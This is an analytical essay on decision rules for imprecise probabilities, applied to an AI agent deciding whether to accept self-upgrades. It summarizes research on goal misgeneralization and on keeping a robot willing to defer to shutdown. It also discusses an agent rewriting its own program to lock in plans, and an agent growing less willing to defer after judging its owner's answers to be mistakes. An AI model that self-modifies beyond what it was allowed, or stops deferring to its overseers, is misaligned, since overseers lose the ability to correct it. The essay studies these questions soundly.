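Before infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy proposed minimax regret for agents whose models describe only part of the world. An agent that improves itself needs to reason about systems at least as complex as itself, and it may know only some facts about them. In Kosoy's simplest example, a model specifies only that two binary digits differ. This rules out 00 and 11 but doesn't determine the probabilities of 01 and 10, so the model corresponds to the credal set of all distributions over those two sequences.

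The agent can hold several incomplete models and give each an ordinary probability. Combining them produces one large credal set. The agent then chooses the strategy with the lowest worst-case regret over that set. A strategy's regret under a distribution is the gap between its expected utility and the best expected utility possible under that distribution. Kosoy describes this as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the distribution to maximize the agent's regret, which explains why the agent may need to randomize.

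Kosoy preferred regret to worst-case reasoning because regret gives an agent a reason to experiment. In a bandit problem, if the worst arms allowed by the agent's model give almost no reward, no strategy can guarantee more than that. Maxmin expected utility then gives the agent no reason to prefer one strategy to another, or even to favor an arm that has done well so far. Minimax regret penalizes missing a good arm, so the agent tries every arm and then concentrates on those that do well.

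The same reasoning applies to a long series of upgrades if they share one value of p and a failure loses 90 without ending the series. An agent that refuses 100 such upgrades may give up an expected 900. It can limit this regret by trying some and stopping if too many fail. But if the first failure ends the series, the agent has no chance to act on what it learns, and experimenting loses most of its advantage.

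Kosoy's agent must also fix its whole strategy in advance, because reapplying minimax regret after each observation can lead to actions that differ from the original strategy. Kosoy left developing a practical algorithm to later work, and infra-Bayesianism went back to worst-case expected utility.

### Training with minimax regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests regret as a training objective for reducing goal misgeneralization, in which a trained AI agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one task, a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese.

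Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce this mouse. If the cheese is nearly always away from the corner after training, the mouse will nearly always fail.

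In regret-based training, an adversary chooses the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the largest expected regret within ε of its minimum, the policy is within ε of the best for any mix of those mazes.

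They compared the methods in three small maze tasks. In some mazes, called revealing mazes here, the right and wrong goals call for different behavior. They varied the share of these mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested each policy on 256 revealing mazes. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the tasks until revealing mazes made up about 10% of the mix. In the third task, about 1% was enough. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, where ordinary training failed. The strongest combination succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tried.

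That combination used an algorithm that solved each maze to find the best possible score. Without that algorithm, the adversary had to use the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the maze. This worked badly in a harder task with keys and chests, where the agent seldom got a high score by luck. The adversary therefore underestimated regret in the mazes that mattered, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training.

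Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that training on worst-case reward can fail where training on regret succeeds. If some mazes have no reachable cheese, every policy scores badly there, and an adversary that selects mazes for low scores can keep choosing them. Those mazes have zero regret because no policy could have done better.

The results offer limited support for using minimax regret to decide on an unverifiable upgrade. The theorem assumes that the policy can see which maze it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in each and reduce its largest regret to zero. An agent in the standard case can't see p, and its largest regret is at least 3.2 even if it randomizes. The experiments also assume that the trainer can produce the revealing situations and score them correctly, whereas an upgrade is unverifiable partly because the agent may be unable to do either.

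Minimax regret may be more useful for testing upgrades than for deciding whether to adopt them. An agent could search for the situations where its present program beats the proposed one by the widest margin. The present program's score is a lower bound on the best possible score, so the agent would not have to solve each situation perfectly. This search could find rare failures that an average over ordinary tests would hide, but only if the failures can occur in the test environment and the agent can recognize them there.

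## What do rules for imprecise probabilities advise when the probabilities disagree?

Maxmin expected utility and minimax regret both give a definite recommendation when the probability functions in a credal set disagree. An agent could instead prefer one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. In the standard case, upgrading has the higher expected utility under the functions with p below 0.10, and refusing does under those with p above 0.10. This agent therefore prefers neither option, and its preferences are incomplete.

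Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent would upgrade if the upgrade became even slightly better. But if a sound upgrade were worth 11 instead of 10, the expected utility of upgrading at p = 0.15 would only rise from −5 to −4.15. Refusing would still be better under some functions, so the agent would still have no preference. In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni calls this insensitivity to mild sweetening and considers it a hallmark of suspended judgment. Some research would not help the agent decide either. For example, the agent would learn a good deal from a study that narrowed the range of p to 0.03 to 0.12, but it would still have no preference.

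### Three permissive rules

An agent with incomplete preferences can still rule some options out. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing so:

- **Interval dominance** excludes an option if its highest expected utility over the credal set is below the lowest expected utility of some other option.
- **Maximality** excludes an option if some other option has a higher expected utility under every function in the set.
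- **E-admissibility**, which Isaac Levi proposed, excludes an option unless it has the highest expected utility, or ties for it, under at least one function in the set.

All the rules permit both upgrading and refusing in the standard case. Upgrading is worth between −5 and +9, and refusing is worth 0, which falls within that range, so interval dominance excludes neither. Upgrading is better at p = 0.01 and refusing is better at p = 0.15, so the other two rules exclude neither.

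Interval dominance excludes the fewest options, because it compares the best case for one option with the worst case for another. Suppose the same upgrade also comes in a bloated package that wastes memory and is worth 1 less whatever p is. The ordinary version is worth between −5 and +9, and the bloated one between −6 and +8. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits the bloated package. Maximality excludes it, because the ordinary version is better under every probability function.

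Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when there are three options. One example uses upgrades A and B from the discussion of worst-case rules. The agent can adopt only one of them, and the riskier A is, the safer B is.

| Failure probability of A | Value of A | Value of B | Value of refusing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +9 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.08 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 0.15 | −5 | +9 | 0 |

Refusing both is never the best option, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it, because neither A nor B is better than refusing in every row. Every member of the committee wants the agent to upgrade, but they disagree about which upgrade it should adopt.

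If the agent can toss a fair coin between A and B, the two rules agree. The toss is worth +2 under every function, so maximality too now excludes refusing. The rules agree quite generally when such mixtures are available. *Results*, the judges' report on a 2026 essay competition, notes that under standard assumptions, an option that is not best under any function is worse under all of them than some random mixture of the others. Once the coin has landed on A, both rules permit the agent to adopt A, but maxmin expected utility does not.

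### Choosing between permitted options

None of these rules determines what the agent should do in the standard case, but it must do something. DiGiovanni argues that it need not settle on a single weighing of the possibilities. It can use expected consequences to narrow down its options as far as the evidence allows and then choose on other grounds. For people, those grounds might be moral duties that do not depend on total consequences. An agent considering an upgrade may have promised its users not to change without notice, and that promise could decide its choice. If it has no such reason, it may pick either option.

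DiGiovanni also suggests investigating whether minimax regret could help where maximality gives little guidance, but the two versions of minimax regret disagree about the standard case. Another way of completing the agent's preferences leads back to maxmin expected utility. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, recount a theorem by Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler that an agent must follow maxmin expected utility if it can compare any two options and meets two conditions. It must keep every preference that all the functions support, and it must choose a certain outcome over an uncertain option unless all the functions rate the uncertain option at least as highly. Such an agent refuses in the standard case. The permissive rules therefore leave the disagreement between the earlier rules unresolved.

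DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that we understand the total consequences of our actions too coarsely for an impartial altruist to have any justification for preferring one action to another. Some critics think maximality is too permissive to be right, and take such conclusions as evidence against imprecise credences. DiGiovanni replies that the difficulty comes from the enormous scope of impartial altruism, and that maximality gives sensible advice about ordinary goals. For instance, no plausible probability function makes wandering blindly in the road safer than using the sidewalk.

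The same is true of upgrades. If p were between 0.01 and 0.08, all three rules would require the agent to accept. DiGiovanni also allows people to trust an intuitive comparison when they understand the mechanisms deeply and have a record of success in similar situations. An agent may meet both conditions for a new sorting routine but neither for the first rewrite of its own reasoning.

More awkwardly, maximality's advice can change abruptly. If p is between 0.01 and 0.099, the agent must upgrade. If the range extends to 0.101, the agent may refuse, although only about 1% of the range lies above the break-even probability. DiGiovanni admits that the exact ends of a range are partly arbitrary but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. That is plausible as a claim about belief, but it does not help an agent whose decision depends on the third decimal place of the range's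 upper end. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* explores whether an agent can use more of the information in its credal set than the points on which all the probability functions agree.

### Bewley's status-quo rule

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a tie-breaker that he called inertia, here called the status-quo rule. Under this rule, an agent leaves its current state only for an option that is better under every probability function in its credal set. In the standard case, upgrading is worse than refusing at p = 0.15, so the agent refuses.

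Now suppose a vendor installs the upgrade overnight, and the agent can remove it for free until it takes effect at the next restart. The payoffs and the evidence are the same as before. Removing the upgrade is better only if p is above 0.10, and the agent's range includes lower values, so the agent keeps an upgrade it would have refused the day before.

The verdict therefore depends on which version counts as the present one, and that can be unclear. Before the restart, for example, the old program is still running but the new one is due to replace it. Anyone who controls the installation schedule can use this to steer the agent. A real drawback to switching would be a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but the agent should then subtract it from the value of switching.

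The status-quo rule is also less cautious about ruin than it first appears. An agent that follows maxmin expected utility, unlike one that follows the status-quo rule, would remove the vendor's upgrade, since removing it guarantees 0. The two rules also disagree about the flawed program considered earlier. The agent would replace it under maxmin expected utility but keep it under the status-quo rule, provided that the agent regards every combination of the two programs' failure probabilities as possible. In one such combination, the old program is harmless and p is 0.15, so keeping the old program is better.

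The status-quo rule does protect an agent from a series of bad exchanges. Suppose an agent that follows maximality has accepted the upgrade but not yet installed it. Someone offers to cancel the installation, and the agent may agree because neither option is better under every function. The same person then offers to restore the upgrade for a fee of 1, and the agent may agree again, since the upgrade is now worth between −6 and +8. The agent is then back where it started but has lost the fee. An agent that follows the status-quo rule would decline the first exchange. As long as its credal set stays the same, it accepts only exchanges that are improvements under every function, so no series of exchanges can leave it worse off under all of them.

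DiGiovanni answers that an agent with incomplete preferences has no strict preference for making some of these losing exchanges, and that it can avoid the others by considering its earlier choices. Whether an agent may consider its earlier choices is the main issue in a well-known argument against imprecise credences.

### Elga's argument for sharp credences

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational agent has a precise credence in every proposition. He considers an agent who is offered two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The agent is offered bet A first, then bet B immediately after deciding on A.

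| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value if H has probability 0.10 | Expected value if H has probability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent cares only about money, knows in advance that both offers are coming, and learns nothing about H between them. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so declining both is worse whether or not H is true. Elga's main premise is that a rational agent will accept at least one. An agent with a precise credence always does, because bet A is worth taking if the agent's credence in H is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%.

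Now suppose the agent's credences in H run from 10% to 80%. Bet A has a positive expected value under some of its probability functions and a negative one under others, so all three permissive rules allow the agent to decline it. They also allow the agent to decline bet B when that offer comes. The agent can therefore follow its rule at each step and still give up the guaranteed $5 from taking both bets.

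The same thing can happen with upgrades, even when less is at stake. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether most of its tasks next year will be long or short. It is offered an upgrade that gains it 0.60 if most are long and loses it 0.50 if most are short. The next upgrade it is offered gains it 0.60 if most are short and loses it 0.50 if most are long. Installing both guarantees a gain of 0.10. If the agent's credence that most tasks will be long runs from 10% to 80%, the permissive rules let it decline both upgrades.

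This version assumes that the agent survives a failed upgrade and can still benefit from the other. If either upgrade could destroy the agent, the other could not make up for the loss, so accepting both would no longer guarantee a gain. Elga's argument therefore applies more directly to a series of modest upgrades than to a single choice that might be ruinous.

A stricter rule could prevent the agent from declining both bets, for example by having it evaluate bets at the midpoint of its range, here 45%. But a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga finds this self-defeating, because people adopt imprecise credences when they think the evidence is too vague to support such an exact figure. The objection also bears on minimax regret, since Manski's version of that rule uses the midpoint to choose between two options.

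Alternatively, the agent's first decision might affect its second. Declining bet A could narrow its credences in H to between 60% and 80%, so that it would then accept bet B. Elga objects that the agent learns nothing about H by declining a bet, just as a person learns nothing about whether it will rain by putting on a poncho.

The agent could also keep its credences and plan to accept bet B if it declines bet A, or it could treat declining both as an irrational sequence of permissible choices. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and is offered bet B in two situations. In the first she has already declined bet A, and in the second she was never offered it. Her beliefs about the rain are the same in both, and so are the gains and losses from bet B. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept bet B in the first situation and leave her free to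 decline it in the second. He adds that a bare rule against breaking plans is implausible.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not determine which precise credence an agent should have. Elga allows that several may be reasonable on the same evidence, so two agents with different priors could both satisfy the requirement and still make opposite choices in the standard case.

### Replies to Elga

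Some imprecise rules avoid the problem if the agent looks ahead. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts that maxmin expected utility is one of them:

1. If the agent declines bet A, it will also decline bet B, whose worst expected value is −$7.50. It will end up with $0.
2. If it accepts bet A, it will then compare holding A alone, with a worst expected value of −$5, with holding both bets, which guarantees $5. It will accept bet B.
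3. The agent foresees this, so it accepts bet A and then bet B.

An agent that follows a permissive rule can miss the certain $5 even if it looks ahead, because once it has declined bet A, the rule permits it either to take bet B or to decline it. The status-quo rule is worse because it requires the agent to decline both bets. The agent declines bet A because the bet is not better than nothing under every probability function. Even if it held bet A, it would not add bet B, since holding A alone is better under functions that make H unlikely. It would take the certain $5 only if someone offered the two bets as a package.

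An agent could create such a package by choosing among whole plans at the start. A participant in a 2026 forum discussion of Elga's paper, also titled *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, proposes treating the bets as one choice among four options: bet A, bet B, both or neither. Taking both is better than taking neither whether or not H is true, so the agent can exclude "neither" without considering probabilities. An objection in the same discussion, drafted by the language model Claude, is that the Sally problem returns once the agent has declined bet A, because its rule does not then require it to accept bet B.

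To solve this problem, the agent must take its earlier choices into account. Elga assumes a form of separability, the principle that two situations call for the same choice if the available futures are the same in every way the agent cares about. DiGiovanni rejects this assumption and defends "wise choice", an approach developed by Wlodek Rabinowicz. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) likewise argue that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also argues against Elga in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

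Rejecting separability has some appeal here. Sally has no preference between accepting bet B and declining it, so her plan only selects one of two permitted options and never requires her to do something she thinks worse. This makes it easier to defend than a plan that would require an agent to act against its present preferences. It still doesn't answer Elga's question of why a plan should matter to someone who cares only about money. One answer is that Sally can foresee that ignoring her earlier choices may cost her $5.

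An agent that can rewrite its own program has another way to follow its plan. When it declines the first upgrade, it can install a simple, easily checked instruction to accept the second, so that it has no second decision to make. The agent must know about the second offer in advance. Otherwise, it may decline both upgrades and discover only afterwards that it could have had a guaranteed gain.

Levi accepted that a rational agent might decline both bets, because nothing obliges it to use the same probability function each time. Pettigrew argues that a single bad sequence does not show that a decision rule is poor overall, because a tool that performs badly in one situation may make up for it in others. To reject the rule on this basis, someone must weigh its failures against its successes, and that also requires a decision rule.

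### Incomplete preferences in AI safety

So far the preferences have been incomplete because the agent's probabilities disagree. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a human with incomplete preferences and a robot that has to learn them. The robot's only goal is to satisfy the human's preferences. It can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may then let it act or switch it off.

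Benavoli and colleagues model this as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends messages to the other. The human's messages are preferences between possible actions, and the robot uses them to estimate the human's utility function. If the human is fully rational, the robot is always willing to defer. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot remains under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants.

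Incomplete preferences can look like mistakes. A person forced to choose between two options they cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will appear less than fully rational to the robot, so they conclude that the model must let the human leave options unranked.

The same thing could happen if an agent asked its owner about the upgrade in the standard case. An owner who also thought that p was between 0.01 and 0.15 might say yes on Monday and no on Tuesday. If the agent thought the change was a mistake, it might become less willing to defer to the owner. Letting the owner answer "I can't compare these" would avoid that misunderstanding, but the agent would still not know whether to upgrade.

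The argument assumes, among other things, that the robot has no goals of its own, and the paper uses a utilitarian framework without endorsing it. The paper shows what a robot must be able to represent to learn from such a person, but not that the robot should have incomplete preferences about its own upgrades or use a credal set for the chance of failure.

The paper also proposes that an instruction to shut down take absolute priority over the robot's other tasks, so that no gain on a task could justify ignoring it. An owner could give a ban on self-upgrades the same priority. The agent would then refuse the upgrade in the standard case without estimating p. But absolute priority suits an instruction that the agent can be sure of obeying. If the agent instead gave absolute priority to minimizing its chance of ruin, and its present program were safe, it would refuse every upgrade with any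 chance of ruin, as it would under maximin.

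## Can an ambiguity-averse agent keep its plans over time?

An agent that follows maxmin expected utility may make a plan, learn nothing relevant to it, and then refuse to carry it out. For example, the agent welcomed the coin toss between upgrades A and B, but it might want to back out once the coin had landed.

### A coin and two patches

A program has a fault, and exactly one of two patches, A and B, will fix it. The agent knows only that the probability that A works is between 0.4 and 0.6. Installing either patch lowers the agent's payoff by 0.50. The patch that works then adds 1.10, and the other adds nothing. A fair coin, independent of which patch works, decides which one the agent may install.

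If q is the chance that A is sound, installing A is worth 1.10q − 0.50 and installing B is worth 1.10(1 − q) − 0.50.

| Chance q that A is sound | Value of A | Value of B | Value of accepting whichever patch the coin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.16 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.05 |

If the agent answers before the toss, it accepts, because accepting has an expected value of +0.05 under every probability function. If it answers after the toss, it faces a single patch whose worst expected value is −0.06, so it refuses and gets 0, even though the toss gave it no evidence about which patch is sound.

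An agent that foresees this can protect its 0.05 by answering without looking at the coin, and it would give up as much as 0.05 to avoid looking. It can also rewrite itself to accept whichever patch comes up. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that dynamically inconsistent AI systems have an incentive to modify themselves, and that such modification is inherently risky. So a rule that makes an agent wary of self-upgrades can also give it a reason to perform one. The rewrite needed here is tiny and easy to check, but an agent that expected many such cases might want to replace the whole rule.

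An agent that doesn't foresee the problem does worse. Suppose it must pay 0.01 to enter the draw. It pays because its plan is still worth +0.04, but then it refuses the patch and loses 0.01 for certain. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this kind of choice naive. In their version, someone ends up with a bet that pays slightly less, whatever happens, than another available bet. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, defends ambiguity aversion against most of their criticisms but agrees that naive choice is irrational.

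### Two principles that conflict

An agent has dynamic consistency if, at each later step, it is still willing to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. The agent with the patches lacks it. Consequentialism here means choosing at each step only by what can still happen, so a consequentialist agent ignores its past choices, missed payoffs and events it now knows did not occur.

Ellsberg's urn shows why someone with the usual preferences cannot satisfy both principles. Suppose this person learns that the ball is not yellow before choosing a bet.

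1. Bets I and III now both win on red only, and bets II and IV both win on black only. A consequentialist must therefore make the same choice between I and II as between III and IV.
2. At the start, the chooser preferred I to II and IV to III. Dynamic consistency requires the chooser to stay with red in the first pair and with black in the second.
3. No choice of color satisfies both requirements.

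Under maxmin expected utility, the usual method is to update each probability function separately by Bayes' rule. The probability of red then ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3, so the chooser bets on red in both pairs and abandons the plan to take bet IV.

The conflict does not depend on this method of updating. Siniscalchi explains that consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle plus his updating rule, and Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle. A model of ambiguity can therefore have any two of three properties: consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full generality in the attitudes to ambiguity it allows. It can also keep a little of each.

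Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave minimax regret and Bewley's approach out of their critique, but the patches can test those rules too. Under minimax regret, the agent accepts after the toss as planned, because the largest regret is 0.06 for accepting and 0.16 for refusing. The example of the student who kept postponing work for an exam shows that this rule can fail in other cases. Under the status-quo rule, the agent accepts before the toss because accepting is better under every function. After the toss, neither option is better under every function, so the agent goes through with the patch only if its earlier acceptance counts as the status quo.

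### Paying not to know

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan among those it will follow. It satisfies consequentialism and accepts that its later preferences may differ from its present ones. It never ends up with a certain loss, but it may refuse free information.

In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, an agent can choose between bets III and IV at once, or first hear whether the ball is yellow. A yellow ball wins $100 under either bet, and if the ball isn't yellow, the agent picks red or black. With utility measured in dollars, an agent choosing at once takes bet IV, which is worth $66.67 under every probability function. If it waits and hears "not yellow", it will switch to red. Waiting therefore amounts to taking bet III, whose worst expectation is $33.33, so the agent would pay up to $33.33 to avoid the news.

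Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who chose not to look at the data should be embarrassed. They allow that commitment can be rational in a game, where it influences an opponent, or against a craving for cigarettes, which a smoker can't reason away. Unlike an opponent or a craving, an agent's way of representing uncertainty is a tool that the agent adopted and can replace if it gives bad results.

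Siniscalchi replies that the example does not show a dislike of information. The two options differ both in what the agent will know and in whether it can commit to bet IV, and the agent gives up the information to be able to commit. Similarly, preferring an even chance of 10 or 0 to a certain 2 doesn't show a love of risk, because the gamble also has a higher average. Isolating the agent's attitude to information requires letting it commit to a full plan in both cases. Information then can't hurt, because the agent can plan to ignore it.

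In the original example the news is useless even to an agent that can commit, so Siniscalchi changes the payoffs. Suppose the only bets available without news are bet III, worth at least $33.33, and a bet on black alone, worth at least nothing. With news, the agent can pick the winning side if the ball is yellow and bet on red or black if it is not. Committing to black when the ball is not yellow would reproduce bet IV, worth $66.67, so the news is valuable to an agent that can commit. Without commitment, the agent would switch to red and get only $33.33, the same as without news. The inability to commit therefore cancels all of the news's value in this example, but only part of it in a richer example of Siniscalchi's.

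This answers the charge of confusion, but it does not fully explain why the agent should keep preferences that it has to guard against. Siniscalchi replies that we should study only preferences that survive reflection. If an agent has considered the conflict and kept its preferences, calling them embarrassing merely expresses a taste for dynamic consistency. That seems fair as a description of people. But a self-modifying agent can literally do what Al-Najjar and Weinstein recommend, and in the patch example its own present preferences favor doing so. Such an agent is worse off keeping the rule and paying to avoid the coin whenever a simple, checkable change to its program would cost less.

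### Acting on sunk costs

Alternatively, the agent can keep its original plan and give up consequentialism. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such an agent will let sunk costs affect its choices.

In their example, with the amounts scaled to Ellsberg's prizes, the chooser first decides whether to invest a sum that raises the payoff on yellow from nothing to $100. The chooser then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets $100 on red or black. Suppose the investment costs $30.

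| Plan | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
| Invest, then bet on black | $36.67 |
| Invest, then bet on red | $3.33 |
| Don't invest, then bet on red | $33.33 |
| Don't invest, then bet on black | $0 |

The best plan is to invest and then bet on black. If the investment costs more than $33.33, the best plan is to keep the money and bet on red. So two agents who started with the same beliefs, have both heard that the ball isn't yellow, and face the same two bets will bet on different colors because one of them has already spent $30. That money doesn't affect the difference between the two bets.

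An agent choosing patches could behave the same way. Even after learning that a third kind of fault is absent, it might install patch B if it had paid for protection against that fault and patch A if it had not.

Siniscalchi thinks the talk of sunk costs is partly rhetoric. The cost only determines which plan is best at the start, and the same difference in behavior would appear if investing were free and one compared the two branches. This is right, but the behavior is still odd, because the agent's choice depends on what it would have received in an event that it knows did not happen.

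### Resolute choice

The simplest way for an agent to keep a plan is to carry it out because it made the plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice. In the patch example, the resolute agent decides before the toss to accept whichever patch comes up, and then does so.

This plan requires the agent to act against its preferences at the time, unlike Sally's plan in the discussion of Elga's argument. Once the coin has landed, an agent that follows maxmin expected utility strictly prefers to refuse the patch. To accept it as planned, the agent must either change how it evaluates options or have something in its program that overrides this preference.

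There is a good argument for the override here, because the agent knew all along that the coin would pick one patch or the other, and the result tells it nothing about which is sound. The argument is weaker if the agent has learned something relevant since it made the plan, or has become a better reasoner. After a successful upgrade to its judgment, the agent may see mistakes in a plan it made earlier. Dynamic consistency is valuable when the later self knows no more than the earlier one foresaw, but it is no reason to follow an old plan that rests on an error.

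### Rectangular credal sets

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency by limiting which credal sets an agent may have. Their condition, rectangularity, depends on what the agent is going to learn. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein state it, a set is rectangular if, for any two probability functions P and Q in it, the set also contains the function that takes the probability of each piece of news from P and the probabilities given that news from Q.

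Ellsberg's urn fails the test if the chooser learns whether the ball is yellow. Let P give black a probability of 0 and yellow 2/3, and let Q give black 2/3 and yellow 0. P gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, and Q gives red a probability of 1/3 given "not yellow". Combining the two gives red a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. But the chooser knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red, so every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3.

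Adding the missing functions would widen the range for the probability of red to between 1/9 and 1, and lower the worst expectation of bet IV from $66.67 to 0. The agent would then prefer III to IV from the start, so it would not change its plan later. But this consistency requires the agent to discard the one thing it knew for certain about the urn.

The same treatment removes the conflict over the patches. The enlarged set allows q to depend on which patch the coin selects, so it includes a function under which the selected patch, whether A or B, is sound with probability 0.4. Under that function, accepting the selected patch is worth −0.06, so the agent refuses both before and after the toss.

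These are the beliefs of someone who suspects that the coin is rigged. A Bayesian would also refuse either patch if they thought the offered one had a probability below about 0.455 of being sound, perhaps because the vendor knew which one worked. In this example, though, the agent knows that the coin is fair and unconnected with the patches, and rectangularity requires it to reason as if it did not know that the coin and patches were unconnected.

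Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the approach covers only the learning situations that suit it. If the urn's composition determines the credal set and the news happens to be "not yellow", a theory of rational choice should still prescribe a choice.

### Hill's defense: what does the agent expect to learn?

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict rests on a mistake about plans. A plan covers the situations the agent expects it might be in. The usual argument assumes that the agent expects to hear only whether the ball is yellow. But an agent considering Ellsberg's bets may expect to hear nothing, or the exact color, or may have no idea which of these will happen.

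Hill gives the example of an investor in a drug company whose product has a 1/3 chance of regular performance and unknown chances of good and bad performance. She thinks the company may either report whether performance is bad or report nothing. She can have Ellsberg's preferences now, keep them if she hears nothing, and reverse one of them if she hears "not bad", and still be dynamically consistent by Hill's definition. Her present preference between two plans matches her preference in at least one situation she foresees, which is all the definition requires when the foreseen preferences disagree.

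Hill proves that if the agent does know exactly which reports are possible, and those reports divide up the possibilities without overlap, dynamic consistency makes her credal set rectangular. This is a better reason to assume rectangularity than the wish to avoid trouble. An agent whose credal set has any other shape must either be dynamically inconsistent or expect to learn something different from what the theorist assumed.

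Hill applies the same idea to free information. Choosing whether to look changes what an agent expects to learn, so it may also change the agent's credal set, much as buying insurance can change the probability of damage. Hill proves that a dynamically consistent agent welcomes the information, whatever decision it faces afterwards, if and only if its credal set after choosing to look lies inside its credal set after declining. The investor can satisfy this condition if she thinks a report on bad performance will come in addition to the report she already expects, but she may refuse it if she thinks it will replace that report. Hill concludes that an agent refuses information only when looking would mean losing other information it expected to get.

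This is persuasive for the investor, who has been told little about what the company will disclose. The patches are a harder case, because the agent knows that it will see the coin and nothing else. By Hill's theorem, a consistent agent that has chosen to look must have a rectangular credal set, and the only rectangular sets inside its original one each contain a single value of q. So the agent must either settle on one probability, as a Bayesian would, or face some decisions in which it would rather not look. Looking at the coin would also remove the hedge between the two patches, but it is hard to name any other news that the agent would miss by looking.

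### Dropping probability functions to save the plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead let the update depend on the plan. After receiving news, the agent discards the probability functions that would make it abandon its plan and updates the rest by Bayes' rule.

In the sunk-cost example, the agent that invested $30 planned to bet on black. According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, it must discard every probability function that gives black a probability below 1/6. Given "not yellow", the probability of black then ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. Red has the same range, so betting on black is again among the best options. An agent that did not invest has the same evidence about the urn but discards nothing, so its probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

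In the patch example, an agent that updated this way would have to rule out values of q below about 0.455 if the coin selected A, and above about 0.545 if it selected B. It would become more confident in whichever patch it had planned to accept. This looks like wishful thinking, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to it for that reason. Beliefs should respond to facts, but here they respond to what the agent wants to do.

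Siniscalchi, who elsewhere defends the right to give up either principle, has misgivings too. In a variant of the urn with 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, the chooser again hears that the ball isn't yellow and bets on red or black. If yellow would have paid nothing, the best plan is to bet on red, and the update keeps the whole credal set. If yellow would have paid the same prize as a winning bet, betting on black is also a best plan. A chooser who has adopted the plan to bet on black must discard every probability function except the one that gives each color 1/3. The news is the same in both cases, yet ambiguity about the urn remains in the first and vanishes in the second. Siniscalchi finds this at odds with the usual understanding of ambiguity, which concerns the quality of one's information.

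The method also saves no work. The agent must know the best plan before it can update its beliefs, so the updated beliefs never help it find one. A Bayesian can wait for new information and think only about the situation that has arisen, which may be far less work when there are many possibilities.

### Carrying forward the branches that did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, the approach behind the earlier bandit experiment with traps, avoids discarding functions by remembering more. For each probability function, the agent stores two things after an observation:

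- **A reduced weight.** The agent multiplies the probabilities of what can still happen by the probability that the function gave to the observation, and does not scale them back up to 1. If one function gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the present situation now counts fifty times as much under the first.
- **A fixed amount.** The agent adds the expected utility that its plan would have earned, under that function, if it had observed something else.

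It then chooses the action whose lowest total is highest. Without the fixed amount, a function with a tiny weight could look like the worst case merely because most of its utility lay in other branches.

Suppose the agent with the patches planned to accept whichever one the coin selected, and the coin selects A. Each function gave that result a probability of 1/2. The fixed amount is half the value of B, which the agent would have accepted if the coin had selected it.

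| Chance q that A is sound | Fixed amount from the other branch | Total if the agent accepts A | Total if it refuses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| 0.5 | +0.025 | +0.05 | +0.025 |
| 0.6 | −0.03 | +0.05 | −0.03 |

The lowest total is +0.05 if the agent accepts and −0.03 if it refuses, so it accepts as planned. The agent keeps its hedge after the toss because it still counts the patch it might have had to install. It doesn't need to suspect the coin or become more confident in patch A.

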